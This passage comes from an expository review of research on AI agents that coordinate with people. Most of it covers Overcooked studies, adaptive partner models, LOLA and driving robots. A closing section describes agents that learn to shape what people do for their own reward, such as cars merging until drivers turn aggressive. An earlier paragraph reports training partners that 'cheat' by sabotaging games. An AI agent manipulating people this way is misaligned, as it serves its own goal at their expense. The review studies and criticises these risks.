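Carroll and colleagues instead trained the agent with an imitation of a person. For each kitchen, they collected 12 to 17 usable games of about 1,200 steps, played by pairs of people, and divided them into two sets. On each set they trained a network that takes a description of the kitchen, such as the distance to the nearest onion, and gives a probability for each of the six actions. This training, called behaviour cloning, raises the probability of whatever the person did in that situation. The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by walking into each other, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

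Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a new agent alongside the first clone. The clone never changed, so the agent learned something close to a best response to it. Agents that trained only with a competent clone often let it do all the cooking. In four of the five kitchens, the researchers therefore started by pairing the agent with a copy of itself, then gradually replaced the copy with the clone. They kept the second clone, built from the other set of games, to stand in for a new person in tests.

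Self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with the test clone they struggled to match even an agent that merely imitated people. The clone-trained agent did much better. The researchers also tried a planner that searches ahead for the best actions given a model of its human partner. It did well when that model was the test clone itself, but when it used the other clone as its model, it got stuck in loops and scored little or nothing, even though both clones came from the same pool of players. The researchers had removed all randomness from the clones to make the search feasible, which made loops more likely. Even so, a slightly wrong human model can be nearly useless to an agent that relies on it completely.

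### Results with real people

Carroll and colleagues then had 60 online workers each play all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and than agents from population-based training (p < 0.01). It led in three kitchens and roughly tied in two. This advantage was smaller than the one it had with the test clone.

In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) report that their own self-play agent delivered an average of 3.47 dishes in Coordination Ring when paired with itself and 2.08 when paired with people. The drop was smaller, from 4.36 to 3.68, in Cramped Room, a tiny kitchen where good play depends less on a shared convention.

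Carroll and colleagues' result depends partly on which games they counted. They removed 41 games, some because the recording was incomplete or the person did nothing, and others because the person wasn't cooperating. Many of the uncooperative people watched the agent or got in its way, and the researchers suspected they were testing where it would break. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06). Excluding these games is reasonable in a study of cooking, but people do form a mental model of an agent by testing its limits. For example, a cyclist rode slowly in front of a Cruise car to see what would happen.

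The basic finding held up in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), where 114 people played with several types of agent and clone-trained agents did better than self-play agents (p < 0.001).

### Why the advantage was weaker with people

Carroll and colleagues guess that people adapted to the agents during play, which the test clone couldn't do. In Cramped Room, self-play agents always carried soup to the counter by the same route, even when a person was in the way, so people learned to keep clear. In Coordination Ring, the agents kept colliding with people until the people gave way. These adjustments made up for some of the self-play agents' rigidity. Clone-trained agents needed less accommodation, so they gained less from it.

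The paper presents this as speculation and doesn't measure whether scores rose as people learned. Other causes could have reduced the advantage. The two clones had the same design and probably the same faults, so an agent trained with one was better prepared for the other than for a person. The clones were also poor models of people in two of the kitchens. Finally, the agents in the user study had slightly different training settings from the agents in the reported simulations.

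If the guess is right, the clone-trained agent missed a chance to benefit from people learning to work with it. The only stand-in for a person in its training was a fixed clone, so it couldn't plan for a person who learns.

### Partners of varying skill

In self-play, an agent trains with a partner that is as skilled as it is and shares its habits. Strouse and colleagues instead trained an agent with partners that varied in skill and habits, without using any human data, in a method they call fictitious co-play. They first trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved each one at the start of training (when it acted at random), halfway to its final score, and at the end. They then froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to do well with any of them. Because the partners were frozen, the new agent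 had to do all the adapting.

Training with unskilled partners was essential. The table shows the average number of soups per game, across five kitchens, for agents trained with and without them.

| Partner in the test | Trained with partners at all three stages | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned human | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of varying skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

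Adding more self-play agents to the population raised the score with the cloned human, but most of the gain came by 32 agents. The score rose from 8.4 soups with 4 agents to 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

The new agent also delivered more soups with people than self-play or clone-trained agents did (p < 0.001). People preferred it to the clone-trained agent, though the preference was only just significant (p = 0.047). It used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant said that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

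Carroll and colleagues considered whether a clone helps only because its erratic play exposes the agent to more situations, and thought it unlikely. This result weakens that conclusion, since Strouse and colleagues did better with varied partners that imitated nobody. But it isn't a fair test of how much human data can help, because Strouse and colleagues' clone learned from half of only five games per kitchen. A half-trained network is also a strange model of a beginner, because a person new to the game already knows that onions are for cooking.

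### Partners who want something else

All 96 of those partners were trying to score points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows what goes wrong when a person has another preference. In its Distant Tomato kitchen, a soup needs either three onions or three tomatoes, and the tomatoes are further away, so onion soup is the best choice. Every partner in a population trained by fictitious co-play learned to make only onion soup. An agent trained with those partners doesn't recognise what a person who fetches tomatoes is doing. It adds onions to the person's pot, which makes the soup worthless.

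Yu and colleagues' remedy is to give simulated partners a hidden reward of their own:

R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = w · φ(s, a₁, a₂)

Here φ lists the events that occur when the players take actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, such as picking up a tomato or serving a soup, and w is a list of weights. A large weight on picking up tomatoes produces a partner that fetches tomatoes whether or not that raises the score. The researchers drew many random sets of weights and trained a partner for each, alongside a teammate that pursued the real score. They kept the partners that behaved most differently from one another, added some that pursued the real score, and trained the final agent with this mixture.

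The table compares this agent's average score in Distant Tomato with those of agents from three earlier methods.

| Partner | Earlier methods | Hidden preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Script that only puts tomatoes in pots | 15.6 to 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Script that also delivers soup | 164.8 to 180.4 | 234.6 |
| People who preferred onions | 325.1 to 343.7 | 340.3 |

The first row is the most favourable case for the method, because the researchers gave the scripted partner exactly the kind of preference that the earlier methods ignore. The evidence from real people is more modest but still useful. Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, played with the agents. In the Distant Tomato kitchen, the new agent added a wrong ingredient to a pot of tomatoes an average of 0.21 times per game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others. It correctly added a tomato 1.41 times per game, which the others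 never did. In two simpler kitchens that had only onions, all the methods scored about the same.

Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is a sensible choice under some hidden reward. The proof doesn't cover people who adapt, such as someone who starts by fetching tomatoes, sees the agent spoil two soups, and gives up on tomatoes.

### Partners with different conventions

Training partners from different random starting points doesn't guarantee that they learn different conventions, and partners who move differently may still be following the same plan. Two chefs can take different paths to the same pot without affecting how anyone else should play. Sarkar and colleagues therefore count two conventions as different only if a player following one does badly with a player following the other. They train each new partner to score well with a copy of itself and badly with whichever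 earlier partner it is most compatible with.

This goal rewards cheating. A partner can put a plate in an odd place at the start and check whether the other player picks it up. Only its own copy does, so with anyone else the partner can stop cooperating. It then scores badly with the others without having a new convention. To prevent this, the researchers start some training games with a mixture of moves from matched and mismatched pairs, then have the partner play on with its own copy. A partner that sabotaged every game with a strange start would now lose points. In a simple test game, two players move along a line, and stepping off it ruins the score. A player stepped off in 16% of mismatched games without this safeguard and in none with it.

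Sarkar and colleagues trained an agent on eight such conventions and had 25 people play with it. In Coordination Ring, they averaged 3.68 dishes, compared with 2.08 for the self-play agent and 2.48 for an agent trained without the safeguard. The new agent also did slightly better than a human expert, who averaged 3.25 (p = 0.045), but a different group of only eight people played with the expert.

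The researchers classified how the 25 people had played, and 20 were closest to the first convention, which the method finds by ordinary self-play. None followed any convention perfectly, so an agent that knew only the most common one would still have met situations it hadn't trained for. However, these recordings come from games with the new agent, so some people may have picked up their convention from it.

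### Generated and adversarial partners

Any fixed set of partners leaves out some styles of play. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) adds some of the missing styles with a generative model, which learns from recorded games to represent each style as a short list of numbers. Changing the numbers produces new partners, including blends of those in the recordings. The method can also adjust the model with a small amount of human data.

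Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, dropped the assumption that an agent should meet these partners at random. They added an adversary, a second network that looks for partners the agent handles badly. If the adversary simply looked for low scores, it would choose partners who stand in a corner and do nothing. It therefore looks for high regret:

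regret = partner's score with its own copy − partner's score with the agent

Suppose one partner scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the agent. The regret is the difference, 60. Another partner stands in a corner, scoring 0 with its copy and 30 with an agent that does all the work. Its regret is −30, so the adversary would not select it. The adversary can change only the list of numbers, not the generative model, so it can't create partners that sabotage the game. As the agent improves with one kind of partner, the adversary switches to another.

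Chaudhary and colleagues had 40 people play one round with each of six agents. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, the new agent scored 38% higher than the previous best method, the one with randomly generated partners. In Counter Circuit, an older kitchen with only onions, their scores didn't differ significantly, possibly because both were near the maximum. The size of the improvement is less certain than the statistics suggest. One p-value is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which 40 people playing one round per agent could hardly produce, so the tests probably treated many measurements from the same game as independent.

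### Varying partners and kitchens together

The methods described so far train a separate agent for each kitchen. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained on many kitchens might learn more general habits, and later researchers found that such an agent works better with people, even if it trains only by self-play. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined varied kitchens with varied partners.

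They first trained self-play agents on computer-generated kitchens and saved each at an early, middle and late stage. They then trained a new agent, also on many kitchens, with six of these agents, frozen at each of the three stages, as its partners. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game. The onions' next positions depend partly on what the partner does, so the agent can't predict them well without some model of its partner.

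In the user study, 73 people each played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained in the one where they were tested. It still scored significantly higher than all of them in both kitchens. People also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. In simulations of 100 other kitchens that were new to every agent, the agents trained on a single kitchen failed almost completely.

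More varied partners can't be the whole explanation. On Zhang and colleagues' measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, their population scored 0.30, about the same as fictitious co-play (0.31) and well below Sarkar and colleagues' method (0.43). The prediction task seems to matter, since scores between separately trained agents fell when the researchers removed it. The study didn't include Chaudhary and colleagues' adversarial method, so it doesn't show whether that method or Zhang and colleagues' works better with people.

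The new agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and it acted differently depending on its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, one pot held two onions and a nearer pot held one. The agent usually put its onion in the nearer pot when its partner was well trained, leaving the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, the agent more often walked to the other pot and completed that soup itself.

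### What a flat score can hide

These studies mainly judge agents by the points they earn with people. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) shows that this measure can leave out a lot. McDonald and Gonzalez presented their experiment as a proof of concept for their research software. Participants played 20 games in Cramped Room with the same fixed self-play agent. Before the games, they sat in a simulated waiting room, as if another player were about to join. After exclusions, the data covered 23 people who played with the agent and 18 pairs of people who played with each other.

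The human pairs improved steadily over the 20 games. People paired with the agent changed how they played, delivering a growing share of the soups, but their joint scores with the agent showed no significant change.

Suppose a pair delivers five soups in every game. The person delivers two of them in the first game and three in the last. A model of the person based on the first game gives a 40% chance that they will deliver the next soup, but by the last game the true chance is 60%. An engineer who watched only the score would see no reason to update the model, because the score never changed.

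McDonald and Gonzalez think the score stayed flat because the agent could do most of the work alone, which masked any improvement by the person. That can't be the full explanation, because the agent delivered about 7.5 soups per game when paired with a copy of itself and substantially fewer with people, so there was room to improve. People may also have learned as much as they could about a partner that never adapted to them.

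The reason people delivered more is also unclear. They may have learned that the agent would fill the pots, or they may have liked finishing the job. They earned 3 cents for each soup delivered, and some may have thought that only their own deliveries counted. The researchers report no statistical test of the change in shares, so the change needs confirming in a larger study.

### Simulated partners who don't learn

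The later methods use partners that differ in skill, preferences and conventions, but each partner keeps the same policy throughout a game. The adversary in Chaudhary and colleagues' method chooses new partners during training, but those partners don't learn about the agent. Training with partners that change during play would remove the assumption that a partner's policy is fixed.

An agent can adapt to a partner during a game and still be unprepared for one who is also adapting. Suppose half the training partners in Coordination Ring always walk clockwise and half always walk anticlockwise. After watching one lap, the agent can be certain which way its partner will go next, and in training it will always be right. A person who is still working out how to avoid the agent might change direction on one lap in five. The agent would be 100% confident in a prediction that comes true 80% of the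 time. Training with more partners of the same two kinds would not correct this overconfidence.

Most of the user studies are too short to reveal such errors. Strouse and colleagues' participants played with each type of agent at most once per kitchen, for one minute. Sarkar and colleagues allowed two 40-second rounds per kitchen, and the studies with 40 and 73 participants allowed one game with each agent. These are reasonable tests of how an agent does with a stranger, but they provide little evidence of how it would do in a twentieth game with the same person.

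The shared score makes the problem harder to see, because an Overcooked player who learns an agent's habits scores more by working around them. A pedestrian who learns that a delivery robot always stops, by contrast, can gain at the robot's expense. Yu and colleagues recognised that people who are told to score highly may adapt to the agent, so they let participants play freely before the scored games and looked at what the agents did as well as at the points. A good score with people may partly reflect the people's effort, and it doesn't show how the agent would do with someone who could gain from its mistakes.

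A better test would combine the methods of two existing studies. Zhang and colleagues recorded how accurately their agent predicted people's movements, but each person played only one game with it. McDonald and Gonzalez followed people for 20 games, but with an agent that had trained only with itself. If researchers recorded an agent's predictions over 20 games with each person, they could see whether those predictions got better or worse as the person learned.

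## How to train agents for partners who learn

In most Overcooked studies, the simulated partners don't learn about the agent they play with. To prepare an agent for people who do, engineers have to decide what a person's behaviour depends on. It could depend only on who the person is, on the agent's current policy, or on everything the person has seen the agent do. Models based on these assumptions can fit the same records but lead the agent to choose different actions.

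### Three models of one person

Suppose a robot and a person carry tables through doorways, and at each one they can turn the table clockwise or anticlockwise. They score 10 points if both turn it clockwise, 6 if both turn it anticlockwise, and nothing if they try to turn it in different directions. So far, both have always turned it anticlockwise.

The robot can treat the person as a fixed policy of unknown type. The person has a type k that never changes, such as "always turns anticlockwise", and takes action a in situation s with probability π_k(a | s). The robot gives each type a probability b(k) and updates it after every action:

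new b(k) ∝ b(k) · π_k(a | s)

The symbol ∝ means the robot rescales the results so that they add to 1. After enough doorways, the robot gives a probability of nearly 1 to this person always turning anticlockwise. Its best plan is then to turn anticlockwise too, which scores 6 points a doorway.

The robot can instead treat the person's policy as a function R of its own policy π. It then looks for the policy that scores best once the person has responded to it:

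π* = argmax_π V(π, R(π))

Here V is the score when the robot follows the first policy and the person follows the second. If the person always plays the best response, they will turn clockwise when the robot does, so the robot should switch to clockwise at once and expect 10 points a doorway. The records don't contradict this, because the robot has never tried turning clockwise.

Finally, the robot can treat the person as a learner with a mental model m_t, which changes with what the person sees, o_t:

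person's action: a_t drawn from π_H(a | s_t, m_t)

person's learning: m_{t+1} = f(m_t, o_t)

The robot now maximises its total score over all the remaining doorways, because what it does at one affects what the person does at the next. Suppose the person will turn clockwise only after seeing the robot try it three times. If the robot switches, it scores nothing at three doorways, and its total is higher only if at least eight doorways remain.

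| The robot's model of the person | Best plan | Expected points, 5 doorways | Expected points, 10 doorways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns anticlockwise | Anticlockwise | 30 | 60 |
| Matches the robot's policy at once | Clockwise | 50 | 100 |
| Switches after three clockwise attempts | Anticlockwise for 5, clockwise for 10 | 30 | 70 |

If the person needs three attempts, a robot that expects an immediate response will plan on 50 points from five doorways and get 20. The learner model includes the other two models as special cases, one in which f never changes the mental model and one in which f corrects it immediately. But the learner model is harder to fit, because engineers need data on how people change as well as on what they do.

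### Inferring a partner from recent games

In *CooT* (short for Coordination Transformer), Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) treat a new partner as a fixed policy of unknown type. They gave simulated Overcooked partners hidden preferences, as Yu and colleagues had done, and trained a teammate to play the best response to each one. They then recorded games by 36 of these pairs. From these games, they trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict what a pair's best-responding teammate would do in a new kitchen situation, given five of that pair's past games.

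CooT starts with an empty memory when it meets a new partner. After each game, it adds a recording of that game and, once the memory is full, drops the oldest one. Its parameters never change, so it adapts without further training. It averaged 68.8 points with unfamiliar simulated partners in five kitchens, compared with 56.2 for an agent trained by Yu and colleagues' method. Its advantage was largest in kitchens that demanded close coordination, but it scored no higher than the other agent in the ordinary Coordination Ring kitchen.

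Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when the partner changes without warning. CooT played several games with one simulated partner and then continued with another. One of the three partners preferred to keep moving, one preferred to stand still, and one avoided picking up dishes. The researchers counted how many games CooT needed after the switch to score as well as it did when it played with the second partner without a switch. Across the six possible switches, it needed between one and six games, and 3.67 on average.

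Neither partner in the switch test was learning, so it tested whether CooT could recognise a different partner. Someone who keeps changing is harder to follow. Suppose a person walks clockwise 5 percentage points more often in each game. An agent that predicted the next game by averaging the last five would always be three games behind, so its estimate would be 15 points too low. CooT can give recent games more weight, but the switch test doesn't show how well it would track gradual change.

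CooT performed worse when it was given more than five games of memory. Wang and colleagues think this is because old games no longer represent the partner's current behaviour. But the simulated partners' policies were fixed, so any change in their behaviour must have been a response to changes in CooT's play. If the explanation is right, CooT made its own records of its partners out of date by adapting to them.

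In a study, 36 people each played eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents. CooT averaged 63.5 points and the next best agent 53.0, and half the participants chose CooT as the best partner. Participants rated its adaptivity only slightly higher than the runner-up's (3.1 versus 2.9). People could also learn during the eight rounds, so the scores reflect adaptation by both the people and the agents.

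*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) also assumes that a partner's policy stays fixed throughout a game, but its agent can change its approach partway through. An upper network picks one of five or six "skills" based on what is happening in the game, and a lower network carries out that skill until the agent ends it. Skills trained this way tend to turn into the same behaviour, so the lower network earns an extra reward when its actions under a skill differ from its average behaviour in the same situation.

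Twenty-four people played with this agent and with an earlier skill-based one. The new agent scored higher in all five kitchens, for example 118 against 80 points in Cramped Room and 35 against 20 in Forced Coordination. The paper's text reports improvements of 22% to 47%, but the scores in its table imply 30% to 75%. No study has compared the new agent with CooT directly. The new agent should adapt faster, because CooT has to wait for a game to end before adding it to memory. But the new agent has only a few skills, and a person may do something that none of them suits.

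### Response maps for drivers

The response maps that Broaddus and colleagues fitted to the yielding-policy simulator study describe how drivers' behaviour depends on the policy of the car they meet. A response map gives the driver's acceleration u, on a scale from −1 to 1, as a weighted sum of both cars' recent positions:

u(t) = w_h · x_h(t) + w_av · x_av(t) + b

The lists x_h and x_av hold the positions of the driver's car and the automated car over a three-second window that ends half a second before t, to allow for reaction time. Regression finds the weights w_h and w_av and the constant b that best fit the recorded accelerations. Unlike a game-theoretic model, the map doesn't assume that drivers choose what is best for them.

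The researchers fitted a separate map for each combination of intersection layout, car type and crossing order that had enough data, which gave them 31 maps. In one layout, when an automated car reached the intersection first, drivers braked as it came close if it was the always-yield or the responsive car. If it was the never-yield car, they accelerated, apparently because they expected it to be out of the way soon.

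The maps are easier to interpret than to rely on. Broaddus and colleagues point out that every map's mean squared error was below 1, out of a maximum of 4. This is an undemanding standard, because on a scale from −1 to 1, a model that always predicted zero acceleration would also have an error of at most 1. Separating the data by who crossed first also creates a practical problem, because when a car approaches the intersection, it isn't yet clear which map will apply.

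Three cars' policies give only three points on the function R. To choose a new policy, engineers would have to estimate how drivers respond to untested cars. The maps also treat a driver's twelfth encounter like the first, since the only history they include is a few seconds of movement.

### Influence that fades

A robot that models how people respond can choose actions to influence them. Roboticists often model this as a Stackelberg game with the robot as leader, like the one Cooper and colleagues used to punish bullying. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), Sagheb, Mun and colleagues tested whether such influence lasts. They rewarded a simulated car for slowing people down without crashing, and each participant met it 36 times on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

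At first, the car got people to yield, for example by merging in front of them, but the effect wore off. The 45 online participants chose to pass the car significantly more often in their last encounters than in their first. Ten others, who drove with a steering wheel and pedals, made significantly more progress along the road by the end. All ten had practised alone until they reached expert scores, so better car control probably doesn't explain the change. But no group met a car that wasn't trying to slow them down, so some of the change could come from getting used to driving near another car.

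The robot's model assumed that every merge would have the same effect, but people had learned to expect the merge and get round it.

Sagheb and colleagues addressed this by making the robot harder to predict. In their second experiment, 11 people repeatedly crossed a room to fetch blocks while a drone flew across their path. One version of the drone always gave way when a person came within a certain distance. The other randomly switched between waiting until the person was very close and giving way from further off. Over 25 meetings, the unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing up.

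This may have little to do with learning. The unpredictable drone sometimes let people come closer before it backed up, so it could have backed up less even at a first meeting. The predictable drone backed up more in its last eight meetings than in its first eight, but that rise could be due to chance (p = 0.09). *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the method still assumes people best-respond to a robot that leads.

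### Modelling adaptability and learning

Robots that work beside people can also learn how willing each person is to change. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a person carrying a table with a robot remembers only the last few steps and uses them to work out which way the robot is trying to turn. If the two disagree, the person may switch to the robot's way at the next step, and the tendency to do so is the person's adaptability, α. In the doorway example, if someone had a one-in-three chance of switching after each disagreement, the pair would go through an average of three doorways without earning points.

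α is unknown at the start, so the robot can try its preferred way and update its estimate from the person's reaction. If the person seems willing to switch, the robot continues, and if not, it adopts the person's way. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), a robot whose model fixes α at 0 and assigns both goals the same cost always helps with the user's goal. When α is fixed at 1, the robot always goes to the goal it rates best.

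*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) compares robots that infer a person's adaptability with robots that only adapt to the person. In experiments on joint manipulation, social navigation and shared control of a robot arm, teams performed significantly better when the robot inferred adaptability, and people trusted it about as much as the robot that only adapted. The gain came from the many people who were willing to switch plans, because a robot that always followed them would have kept them on a worse one.

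People can adapt to a robot without copying it. Nikolaidis and colleagues designed a table-clearing task in which the robot doesn't know where one of the bins is. When it reaches for a bottle, it can push that bin into a second bin and knock the second bin off the table, along with any cups the person has put in it. Someone who has seen this happen can move the bin next time and otherwise carry on as before. A robot that expected people to adopt its plan completely couldn't represent that kind of learning.

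Adaptability can change too. A person who has followed a robot into several bad turns will probably be slower to follow it again. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, therefore use two hidden quantities. The person's current strategy, z, might be defensive or aggressive driving. A second quantity, φ, describes how the robot's actions change that strategy:

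person's action = π_H(s, z)

next z = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

next φ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

Here a_R and a_H are the robot's and the person's actions. At the first few meetings, φ might describe a driver who becomes more defensive when the robot merges. After twenty merges, the driver may be annoyed enough to speed up at the next one. A robot that tracks φ can merge less often to avoid annoying the driver that much. In one study with 11 people and a drone and another with 20 people in a driving simulator, this approach maintained the robot's influence over more than 25 meetings better than earlier methods did. The robot can solve the full problem exactly only in small settings, so designers have to simplify the problem for realistic ones.

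Tian and Tomizuka (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, estimate the learning rule f itself. They use recordings in which people are still improving, rather than discarding them, to infer how each new observation changes a person's mental model. People easily underestimate a robot's inertia, for example, and a robot that plans with this rule can choose movements that correct the mistake sooner. To make the rule learnable, Tian and Tomizuka had to limit the complexity of the mental models it can represent.

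### Training agents in levels

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) developed NestRL, which trains an agent with partners that adapt during play and doesn't require engineers to write down a learning rule. They used a version of Overcooked in which two players who can't talk to each other can make one of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each player, so they fail unless both choose the same recipe.

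The researchers wrote simple level-0 policies by hand. Each commits to one recipe whatever its partner does. They then trained several level-1 agents with these policies as partners. A level-1 agent isn't told which recipe its partner has chosen, so it learns to watch and follow. In 85.5% of games, it committed to a recipe only after its level-0 partner had.

At level 2, a new agent trained with frozen level-1 agents. Two agents that wait for each other will never make a salad, so the level-2 agent learned to lead. It committed first in 79.6% of games, and when it did, its partner took up the same recipe 84% of the time. In a harder version, where each partner could make only some of the salads, the level-2 agent often picked up one ingredient and held it to see how the partner reacted, although nobody had programmed it to do this.

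The simpler alternative is to train two learning agents together. When Biswas and colleagues did that, agents trained together always succeeded with each other, but they succeeded in only 18.75% of games with agents from other training runs. The agents had developed private signals, such as an arbitrary movement that means "tomato". Biswas and colleagues prove that nested training avoids such signals under certain assumptions, including that the level-0 policies contain none and that each level stays frozen while the next one learns.

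The level-2 agent succeeded 82% of the time with level-1 partners it hadn't met in training, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with level-0 policies. Nested training also raised the success rates of five other network designs from 35–56% to 68–92%. However, the test partners came from the same training process as the partners the agent had learned to lead, so they had learned to follow in much the same way.

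Biswas and colleagues tested NestRL with people. Twenty-five participants played ten games with it and ten with PACE, an earlier adaptive agent. They succeeded in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Their success with NestRL rose over each round of five games, while their success with PACE stayed flat. The researchers attribute the rise to the agent adapting to its partner, but people may equally have learned to follow an agent that leads. The study also can't show how much of the advantage came from nested training, because participants played with the original version of PACE, and in the simulations PACE with nested training did as well as NestRL.

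The level-1 agents adapt during play, but how they adapt never changes, whereas a person might follow the agent for a week and then start insisting on a favourite salad. Biswas and colleagues cite a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner, so any training method has to assume something about how people adapt. NestRL has so far been applied only to players who share a score, and an agent that had learned to expect followers could badly mispredict a pedestrian who gains by delaying it.

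### Anticipating the other's next learning step

Jakob Foerster and colleagues had earlier put the other player's learning directly into an agent's training objective. Their method, LOLA, comes from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of the two players' policies, and let V¹(θ¹, θ²) and V²(θ¹, θ²) be their expected scores. An ordinary learner adjusts θ¹ to raise V¹ as if θ² were fixed. A LOLA agent raises its score after the other player has taken one learning step:

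V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η ∇_{θ²} V²(θ¹, θ²)

The gradient ∇_{θ²} V² is the direction in which the other player's score rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. Because Δθ² depends on θ¹, the agent can affect what the other player learns. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes anticipating the step, where the agent plays well against the policy the other player will have next, from shaping it, where the agent changes its own policy so that the other player learns something more useful to the agent.

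Shaping has a clear benefit in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat, cooperating after the other cooperates and defecting after it defects. Each agent can foresee that rewarding cooperation will teach the other to cooperate. Wang, Song and colleagues proposed a similar reciprocity to explain why students cooperated more with fair agents than with unconditionally cooperative ones.

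But the formula assumes that the other player is a naive learner who isn't trying to shape anyone. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because when two LOLA agents play, each acts as if it can shape the other without having to respond to being shaped. People do try to shape agents, like the participants who rejected low offers in order to train a fairer AI. They also don't learn by small steps along a gradient, and an agent can't read their parameters. LOLA can estimate the other player's policy from play, but with a person both the policy and the learning rule would be guesses.

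### What happens when cars and drivers both learn

Traffic simulations in which many cars learn at once show some of the harm of ignoring other learners. Each car faces a non-stationary problem, meaning that the same choice has different results over time because the other cars keep changing their behavior. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated 22 commuters choosing between a short road and a longer one in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic*. When everyone takes the short road, trips average 53.1 seconds and nobody can gain by switching.

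One automated car quickly learned to take the short road too. The researchers then replaced ten drivers with automated cars that learned at the same time, and tested seven standard algorithms on them. Five never settled on the best route in 8,000 simulated days, even though the remaining drivers weren't changing their habits. The two that did, IPPO and MAPPO, are both reinforcement learning algorithms that limit how much a policy can change in one update.

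Next, the researchers let the drivers adapt by giving them a 10% chance of switching to the other road. IPPO and MAPPO still settled, but into a state that was worse for everyone.

| Algorithm | Average trip, drivers don't adapt | Average trip, drivers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 57.4 s | 70.1 s |
| MAPPO | 54.0 s | 72.3 s |
| The other five | 67.0 to 71.8 s | 65.6 to 72.2 s |

Adaptation therefore wasn't why the algorithms originally failed to converge, and it made little difference to most of those that had failed. It hurt the two that had worked, because their results depended on drivers not switching roads. The simulated drivers are crude, though. Real commuters switch roads when they expect to save time, which may be less disruptive than a random 10% switch.

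Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, used drivers who do learn from experience. Each one keeps an estimate of how long every route takes and updates it after each trip:

new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × latest travel time

One study simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör and turned 377 of them into automated cars. The cars first trained for 3,000 simulated days while the remaining drivers' estimates stayed fixed, and then both groups learned for another 2,000 days. In most cases, the cars' training became more stable in the second period. Cars rewarded at least partly for their own speed had trips 4.2% to 4.6% shorter than before automation, while the remaining drivers' trips were about 0.7% longer.

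So learning on both sides doesn't always cause instability. Each car has less influence in a population of 1,200 than in one of 22. Drivers who average over many trips also change gradually, which may have made them easier to learn alongside. The two studies also judged success differently, and a car's predictions of its own reward can become stable even if it hasn't found the best route.

### Reducing help when people use it to take risks

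Engineers can sometimes respond to adaptation by changing what the agent does, without training it on a model of how people learn. In *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle*, Melman, Beckers and Abbink (2020) describe a lane-keeping aid that guides drivers through forces on the steering wheel. At a fixed speed, it made driving safer and more comfortable. When drivers in a simulator could choose how fast to drive, they began to speed, which cancelled those benefits.

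The researchers then reduced the aid's help above the speed limit. Drivers settled at around the limit, where they still got the full benefit. The original aid had absorbed some of the extra difficulty of going faster, but with the new design, steering became harder again as drivers sped up. The designers needed to know only which way drivers would adapt, and could let them find the right speed themselves. Melman and colleagues say the change worked on drivers subconsciously, which raises the question of when it is acceptable to influence people this way.

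### Could the agent manipulate people?

An agent that can predict how people learn can also choose what to teach them, and it may choose whatever suits its own goal. Sagheb and colleagues (2025) call a robot's policy influential if it raises the robot's reward and changes what the person does, whether or not this serves the person's interests. They warn that uncontrolled influence could harm people, for example if cars merge in front of drivers so often that the drivers become aggressive.

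One reply is that influence is unavoidable. A car that always yields teaches drivers to push in, whether or not its makers have a model of how drivers learn, but with such a model they could anticipate this. That is a good reason to predict people's learning, but it doesn't justify rewarding an agent for changing people. To separate the two, engineers could include the other player's next learning step in LOLA's formula but treat it as a constant during training, so that the agent prepares for the change and gets no credit for causing it. This safeguard could fail if a company then kept whichever agent scored best over several months, for the same reason that population-based training failed Krueger and colleagues' test.

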